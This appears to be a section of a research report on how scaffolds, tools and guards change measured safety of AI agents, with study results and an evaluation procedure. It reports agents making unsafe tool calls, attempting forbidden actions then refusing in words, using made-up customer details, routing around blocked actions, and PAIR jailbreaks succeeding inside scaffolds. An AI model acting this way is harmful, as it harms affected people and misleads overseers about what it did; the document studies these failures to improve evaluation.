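The sycophancy score is the percentage of answers that did not simply side with the user. Map-reduce changed the pooled score by less than half a percentage point, but two of the five models had large changes in opposite directions.

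| Model | Direct use | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |

One possible reason is that the models passed different amounts of information about the user to their workers. Opus included the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions for 50% of the items, and Llama did so for 26%. Opus resisted agreeing with the user on 18.7% of the items where it included this information and 46.0% of the items where it didn't. For Llama the figures were 12.4% and 35.8%. A worker can't adjust its answer to match the user's views if it doesn't receive them. However, Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the items where the user's views came up may differ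 in other ways.

### Why one overall safety score is not enough

Across individual answers, the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variance and the choice of scaffold explains 0.5%. As with the coding scaffolds, the scaffold's share is small largely because individual answers vary so much, and it is compatible with the 7-point loss from map-reduce. Averaging also hides effects on particular models, such as DeepSeek, whose TruthfulQA score varied by 47.5 points across the four set-ups.

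The benchmark's share is larger mainly because models pass 91% of BBQ questions and 34% of sycophancy questions, and the sycophancy test may just be stricter. So although the benchmark's share is about 33 times the scaffold's, this doesn't mean that scaffolds are unimportant for safety.

Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single score averaged over all the benchmarks and scaffolds at 0.251, which would mean that only a quarter of the variance in models' overall scores reflects lasting differences between them. Most of the rest comes from models doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others. But the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, partly because only five models had complete results, so the overall score could be anything from useless to a good guide for telling which model is safer. Leaving out the sycophancy test raises the estimate to 0.58.

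The score's reliability is too uncertain to justify approving or rejecting a model. Tripling the number of benchmarks and doubling the number of scaffolds would raise the estimated reliability only to about 0.51. Even a coefficient near 1 would mean only that the score reliably distinguishes between models, and the safest of them may still not be safe enough.

### The same harmful request in chat and with tools

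None of these scaffolds could affect anything outside the conversation. ReAct's tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's text, and the models used them in about a quarter of runs. Other researchers have given models the same harmful requests both in chat and with tools that appear to act outside the conversation.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, broke the change from chat to agent into steps. They tested eight open models on harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents. The table shows the percentage of requests that each of five of these models refused.

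| Model | Chat | Instructions for an agent, no tools | Tools available, told to reply in words | Tools available, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |

Refusal rates fell for all eight models between the first and last conditions, by 15.5 to 84.4 points. Agent instructions alone had no consistent effect. Refusals dropped once tools were available, even when the models were told to reply in words. The models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests, so the drop was not simply a failure to recognize harm.

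Part of the final drop may come from the added instruction to act. The grading also changed, from a language model judging the chat replies to a program looking for calls to the relevant tools. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found a similarly large effect. One model refused 58% of harmful requests in a chatbot format and 3% of the same requests in an agent format.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how often models with tools made unsafe tool calls on requests they had refused in chat. The rates for five open models ranged from 10% to 52%. Unsafe calls included requesting protected data and leaving out a required approval. The tool versions of the requests named particular tools and the chat versions didn't, so the wording may explain some of the difference.

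How a request is phrased can matter more once a model has tools. In *Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026), three models did nothing unsafe without tools, however the researchers phrased the request. With tools, Qwen3-8B did nothing unsafe when the phrasing was neutral, but it sometimes acted unsafely with each of the five other phrasings.

Scaffolds affect more capable models too. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) used PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewording a harmful request. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests when GPT-5.5 ran alone and on 38% to 60% when it ran inside scaffolds for scientific work. With plain harmful requests, some scaffolds made the models more compliant, while others made no difference or made them less compliant.

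### Refusing in words while acting

A model can also refuse a request after acting on it. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models simulated tools and requests for forbidden actions, most of them framed to get around the models' safeguards. Even when the instructions stressed safety, the model attempted a forbidden call and then refused in 219 runs (about 5%). When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused in words.

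With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of this lead to avoiding tools in general, because every model was safe in only 11% to 24% of the runs where it made at least one call. This explanation may understate Claude's safety, since a model that refuses a harmful request should make no calls.

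Tool use on harmless requests helps show whether a model is avoiding unsafe calls specifically or tool calls in general. In Gupta and colleagues' test, Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe calls, but it used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. Some of its apparent safety therefore probably comes from a general reluctance to use tools.

### Whether the model or the scaffold matters more

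Studies of attacks on agents disagree about how much the scaffold matters, as the coding studies do. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that changing the scaffold changed the attack success rate on the same model by more than a factor of four, and changed which model was safest. In *ActBench* (2026), changing the model had a larger effect than changing the scaffold. With the model fixed, attacks succeeded in at least 73.7% of runs in every scaffold, so the scaffolds differed by at most 26.3 points. The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement, since *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that the scaffold affects safety more for stronger models.

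In *SafeAgentBench*, Yin, Pang and colleagues (2024) compared nine designs for agents that plan for a simulated household robot. They concluded that the design affected safety more than the choice of language model did, except on long tasks. With GPT-4 in every design, the agents carried out between 16% and 60% of the clearly hazardous tasks, such as breaking a vase, and no design refused more than 10% of them. Five designs refused none of the vaguer harmful instructions, perhaps because their output format left no way to refuse.

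However, an agent can seem safe because it is incompetent. To separate the two, Yin and colleagues define θ as the share of safe tasks that an agent completes, and α as the chance that it notices a danger and deliberately fails. If the hazardous tasks are as difficult as the safe ones and the agent doesn't refuse them outright, it completes θ(1 − α) of them. An agent that completes 60% of safe tasks and 45% of hazardous ones therefore has an α of 25%. It fails 40% of the hazardous tasks because of poor planning, and deliberately fails another 15% that it could have completed.

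By this method, poor planning explained more failures than caution did in all nine designs. Much of architecture's effect on safety therefore came from its effect on competence. In the example, a better planner that raised θ to 90% without changing α would make the agent more dangerous, raising the share of hazardous tasks it completed from 45% to 67.5%.

Scaffold design can also improve safety while leaving an agent able to do its tasks. *SafeMind* (2025) describes a robot agent with dedicated safety modules. Its safety rate was 24.5% higher than that of a ReAct agent using the same model, and it still completed 93.8% of its tasks.

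### When actions have effects

*Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025) argues that testing a model alone isolates its judgement about safety from errors in perception and control. Such a test can show that a model doesn't recognise a hazard, but it can't show that an agent will act safely when the model does recognise one. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robot agents, describes tests in which many agents perceived a hazard but still failed to plan and act safely.

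Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant for a colleague's medical leave record. A question-answering benchmark would grade the assistant's reply, and a refusal would pass. But an assistant with access to the personnel database could fetch the record and email it before writing that refusal, and grading only the reply could miss the harm. An agent's actions also change what it sees next, so it can reach situations that no fixed list of questions includes.

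In Rodríguez and colleagues' results, models rank differently in chat than in tests with tools. The rank correlation between refusals in chat and refusals when told to act is only 0.24 across the eight models. Eight models are too few to measure the relationship well, but the result gives a developer little reason to choose a model for an agent by its refusals in chat.

The harm an agent can do also depends on what the scaffold permits. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) points out that a model without permission to change files can't cause the same damage as a model with it. If an assistant's lookup tool can open only the record of the employee who is asking, even a model with a poor safety score can't use that tool to disclose a colleague's record.

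## Planning a safety evaluation for an agent whose components change

A safety test has to cover the exact configuration that the company will deploy, as Gringras concludes from his scaffold experiments.

1. Write down the configuration: the exact model version and settings, the instructions, tools, documents, search index, memory, guards and permissions, and any actions that need a person's approval.
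2. Define harmful outcomes by their effects, such as "a medical record reaches someone with no right to see it", and rate their severity.
3. Run realistic tasks to the end in a copy of the system whose databases and outgoing messages the evaluator can inspect.
4. For each run, record both whether the agent completed the task and whether it did harm.
5. Test components separately to find where the harm comes from, and confirm each fix with more full runs.
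6. Decide in advance which changes will require a new test, and report what the test left out.

### Recording completion and harm separately

Counting forbidden tool calls is a poor substitute for checking effects. The database may have rejected a forbidden call, and an agent can also do harm with calls that the rules allow. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) points to the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard as a benchmark that makes effects easy to check. Its longer tasks run in simulated environments that keep their state, so an evaluator can look at what the agent changed instead of comparing its calls with a reference list.

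Steps 3 and 4 then give four possible results.

| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | Safe completion | Unsafe completion |
| Task not completed | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |

A success rate combines the two cells in the top row, and a harm rate combines the two in the right column. An agent that does nothing has a harm rate of zero.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) applies part of this breakdown to 2,970 runs of customer-service tasks with two small open models. In one set-up, a verifier checked each proposed action against the company's rules and sent back any that broke them. "Unsafe" means that the agent broke a rule, for example by changing a booking before confirming the customer's identity, whether or not anyone was harmed. The table gives percentages of runs on airline tasks.

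| Model and set-up | Safe completion | Unsafe completion | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B alone | 0.0 | 22.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with planner and verifier | 0.0 | 23.3 | 76.7 |
| GLM-4-9B alone | 0.7 | 28.0 | 71.3 |
| GLM-4-9B with planner and verifier | 4.7 | 20.7 | 74.7 |

GPT-OSS-20B never completed an airline task in these two set-ups without breaking a rule, which the success rates don't show. Judged by success rate alone, the verifier also looks slightly harmful for GLM-4-9B, although safe completions rose from about one to seven per 150 runs.

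Failed runs also need to be checked for rule violations. In the study's audit, GPT-OSS-20B used made-up customer or order details in 93.7% of its runs on retail tasks but completed only about 21% of them. So more than 70% of its runs both failed and broke a rule, and a breakdown of completed tasks leaves them out.

Sah and colleagues also report that the verifier blocked up to 94% of rule-breaking actions. This figure seems inconsistent with the audit. At that rate, the verifier would have blocked about 16 violations for each one it let through, but an average run had only about nine proposed steps. The verifier and the audit seem to have counted different things, which is another reason to judge a guard by the effects that remain.

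### A more sensitive guard and more harm

A guard can catch more mistakes and still increase harm, even if the agent errs only by accident. Suppose the company's assistant proposes 10,000 actions, of which 200 are harmful mistakes. The existing guard catches 80% of the mistakes and wrongly blocks 1% of the good actions. A new guard catches 90% but wrongly blocks 6%.

When the guard wrongly blocks an action, the assistant tries another way to finish the task. For instance, if the guard stops it from sending a leave form to payroll, it might email the form to a shared address that the whole department reads. Suppose that 5% of these workarounds do harm, and that the assistant drops an action when the guard correctly blocks it. All the numbers are invented.

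| Per 10,000 proposed actions | Old guard | New guard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful mistakes that the guard misses | 40 | 20 |
| Good actions that the guard wrongly blocks | 98 | 588 |
| Harmful detours after a wrong block | 4.9 | 29.4 |
| Total harmful actions | 44.9 | 49.4 |

Only a count of all harmful effects in full runs with each guard, including those that occur after a block, reveals the problem. Testing both guards on a log of old actions would show missed mistakes falling from 40 to 20, because the log doesn't contain the actions the agent tries instead when the new guard blocks it.

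The fall in the guard's overall accuracy, from 98.6% to 93.9%, doesn't show whether harm has increased. If the new guard wrongly blocked 5% of good actions instead of 6%, its accuracy would still be only 94.9%, but total harm would be 44.5, slightly less than with the old guard.

Because the difference is so small, measuring the total directly would require about 365,000 actions with each guard for an 80% chance of detecting it. Measuring only the uncertain part, the share of detours that do harm, takes fewer runs. The new guard prevents 20 more mistakes and causes 490 more wrong blocks, so it does more harm overall if more than 20/490, or 4.1%, of detours are harmful. An evaluator could deliberately block good actions in 3,000 runs and let the agent continue. If 5% of the detours did harm, the 95% interval would be about 4.2% to 5.8%, entirely above the break-even rate. This method assumes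 that the evaluator already knows the guards' other rates well and that the staged blocks resemble real ones.

The calculation also suggests another fix, which is to change what the assistant does after a block. As with critics, this response can matter more than what triggers it. If the assistant stopped and asked a person after every block, the new guard's total would fall to about 20.

There is some evidence that a blocked action affects what an agent does next. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) inserted one failed action and its error message into the history of an unfinished run, without changing the environment. Later success fell by 4.3 to 4.7 points. Part of the drop came from the extra text, since neutral insertions of the same length also lowered success. The experiment measured completion, so it doesn't show how often agents do harm after a block.

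The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a blocked agent will look for another route to the same goal. It cites results from Sah and colleagues, which it says nobody has independently replicated. Those results fit the claim poorly. The agent stalled or repeated itself in nearly 85% of interventions, and GPT-OSS-20B's unsafe completions were about as common without a verifier as with one.

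### Containing an error and finishing the task

A safeguard can also work almost perfectly while the system fails at nearly all its tasks. Zhang and Chang describe a simulation from *Containing the Cascade* (Divi, Gullapalli and Brahmandam, 2026), which studies how failures spread through a team of agents. In the simulation, removing rollback left containment at 99.5% but cut task success from 83.3% to 2.6%.

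Rollback returns an agent to an earlier checkpoint. The definition in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also includes actions to compensate for past effects, such as cancelling a wrong booking. Without rollback, a system may stop an error from spreading but be unable to continue.

An evaluator who recorded only containment would see no difference between the two versions. The size of the drop depends on the simulation's assumptions, and a real agent might find other ways to recover. The evaluator should therefore test the agent with and without rollback, and include effects that rollback can't reverse, such as sent emails.

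### What 150 incidents show about component checks

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analyses 150 incidents in multi-part AI systems, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. It sorts them by where the fault began: retrieval (38), generation (31), tools (29), the code that coordinates the components (28), and data passing between components (24).

In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing output that passed every health check but was wrong. Teams took an average of 4.2 days to notice such failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new model for representing text, while queries still went through the old one. The retriever kept returning the usual number of documents, most of them irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained.

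A check on what passes between the components could have caught this. The average similarity between queries and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, and the check that Paul and Nandy later tested raises an alarm below 0.62. In their test system, checks of this kind caught 73% of silent failures. They tested the checks by fault injection, deliberately breaking one component and watching the rest. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same technique to teams of agents. Fault injection is good for finding weak components, but it can't show how often the injected faults will occur in use.

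The incident counts are a rough guide at best. Paul and Nandy included only incidents with a documented cause that affected users or alerted the engineers on call, and the companies' reports came from a few organisations. Most of the incidents concern reliability rather than safety. One of their examples also can't be right as described. They blame a failure on a threshold changing from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001, but double-precision arithmetic stores both as the same number.

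### Changes that require a new test

Any change to the configuration can invalidate earlier results, but some changes need a larger test than others. The right-hand column gives suggested starting points.

| Change | Why earlier results may not hold | First test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It may react differently to every other component | The full test |
| Prompt | One instruction can change how often a model refuses | Harmful and borderline requests, plus a sample of ordinary tasks |
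| Tool or tool description | The agent can cause new effects or choose differently | Every task that could involve the tool |
| Memory, documents or search index | The model reads different text | Tasks that depend on stored text, run to the end |
| Guard | Wrong blocks may lead to harmful detours | Full runs in which the guard meets both good and harmful actions |
| Permissions | A mistake that used to fail may now succeed | Every severe-harm scenario |

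Expanding an agent's permissions usually justifies the full test as well. Restricting them still requires a check, because an agent that loses access to a tool may improvise, as it does when an action is wrongly blocked.

Some changes happen without the developer making them. Eight of Paul and Nandy's incidents came from breaking changes in the format of a tool's data, and in another 11, users' queries had drifted away from the documents. A supplier can also update a model without changing its name. A developer should therefore repeat a fixed set of tests on a schedule, and keep testing memory as it fills up, since an agent with a year of stored notes may behave differently from one with an empty memory.

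### Choosing a smaller test

If the full test costs too much to repeat, the developer can concentrate on the tasks that the change is most likely to affect, but should also sample the rest. Zhang and Chang give the reason as a formula. If a share q of tasks belongs to the affected group T, the overall effect is

q × Δ(T) + (1 − q) × Δ(not T),

where Δ is the change in the outcome within each group. Suppose the company changes a tool that 20% of tasks are expected to use. The rate of harm rises by 3 points in that group and by 0.5 points in the other 80%, perhaps because the longer list of tools confuses the model. The overall rise is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 point. A test of the first group alone would give 0.6.

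The developer has to define the groups before the test. If they compared the runs in which the old guard intervened with those in which the new one did, they would be comparing different tasks.

Another way to save money is to test only part of each task. In Zhang and Chang's LoopArena benchmark, six agent controllers ranked similarly on slices of tasks and on full tasks, with a correlation of 0.74, but two of the 13 pairs that could be clearly ordered swapped places. That much error would be acceptable for discarding weak candidates, but not for approving a guard that is only slightly better than its rival.

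Starting from saved states is riskier after a change of model. *Replay Gap* found that states from an old model's logs were often invalid after a switch to a new one, though this evidence comes from a single pilot with a low success rate. Still, a new model may never reach some situations the old one did, and may reach others that no log contains.

The developer can check a smaller test by seeing whether it would have flagged the past changes that the full test showed to be harmful. They should decide in advance which result will trigger a full test. A small test alone can justify stopping a release, because one serious harm in ten runs shows that the harm can happen.

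### Bounding the rate of rare harms

A few hundred runs without harm say little about harms that are rare but severe. If each run has a chance p of causing harm, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this equals 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate of harm | Harms per 100,000 uses at that rate |
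|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 2,951 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 994 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 299 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.0010% | 1 |

The last row would cost about $550,000 at the average price in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Very small tests rule out almost nothing. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a method succeeded in none of 16 attempts, but the 95% interval for its success rate, which uses a slightly stricter formula, still extends to 20.6%.

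If one harm occurs in 300 runs, the bound rises to about 1.6%. The bound also assumes the evaluator notices every harm. If grading catches only 80% of harms, the bound for n clean runs is 3/(0.8n), or 1.25% for 300 runs. Running 30 tasks ten times each also gives a weaker bound than running 300 different tasks.

Evaluators can learn more from the same number of runs by creating dangerous situations on purpose, for instance by including two employees with the same name. If the assistant discloses nothing in 300 such tests, its disclosure rate in those situations is probably below 1%. If those situations arise in one of every 1,000 real tasks, they contribute at most about one disclosure per 100,000 tasks. This estimate requires good data on how often the situations arise, and it doesn't cover dangers the evaluator didn't think of.

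If a harm is so severe that even the lowest rate the developer can practically measure would be unacceptable, it's better to limit what the agent can do. The company could remove the assistant's access to medical records or require a person to approve each disclosure, and then test whether that restriction works.

### What the EU code asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supports testing models with realistic scaffolds. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and mainly addresses weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The Commission says providers can rely on the code to comply with their obligations under the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers can also comply in other ways, and enforcement starts on 2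 August 2026.

Companies that sign the code commit to tests that match a model's expected use, with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". They consider the systems they plan to build with the model and known uses of similar models. They also test whether their safeguards work, and state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold. They run lighter tests at trigger points, which can include changes in user access or in what the model can affect.

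This agrees with the procedure above, but the code covers models, not the systems that other companies build with them. A developer can test its model in a typical assistant, but can't test it with every retriever, guard and set of permissions that customers will add. When the company in the example replaces its guard, the code doesn't require anyone to test the assistant again.

The code also lets a provider skip outside evaluation of a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Part of the evidence is a component score, since the new model must score no higher than the assessed one on light benchmarks relevant to the risk. The provider must also foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise, and know of no difference in the model's design, abilities or safeguards that would materially increase it. These conditions make the exemption safer than relying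 on scores alone. But two models with similar scores can react differently to the same scaffold, so a short test in the expected scaffolds would strengthen the case.

Gringras says that the safety benchmarks in developers' model cards, the documents that accompany a release, come from direct calls to the model. Tests for dangerous capabilities can be more elaborate. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight companies' testing with the code, records flexible token limits in tests of cyber skills. These tests are meant to find the most a model can do, which suits the study of deliberate misuse, but they don't measure how often an ordinary assistant with a particular guard does harm by accident.
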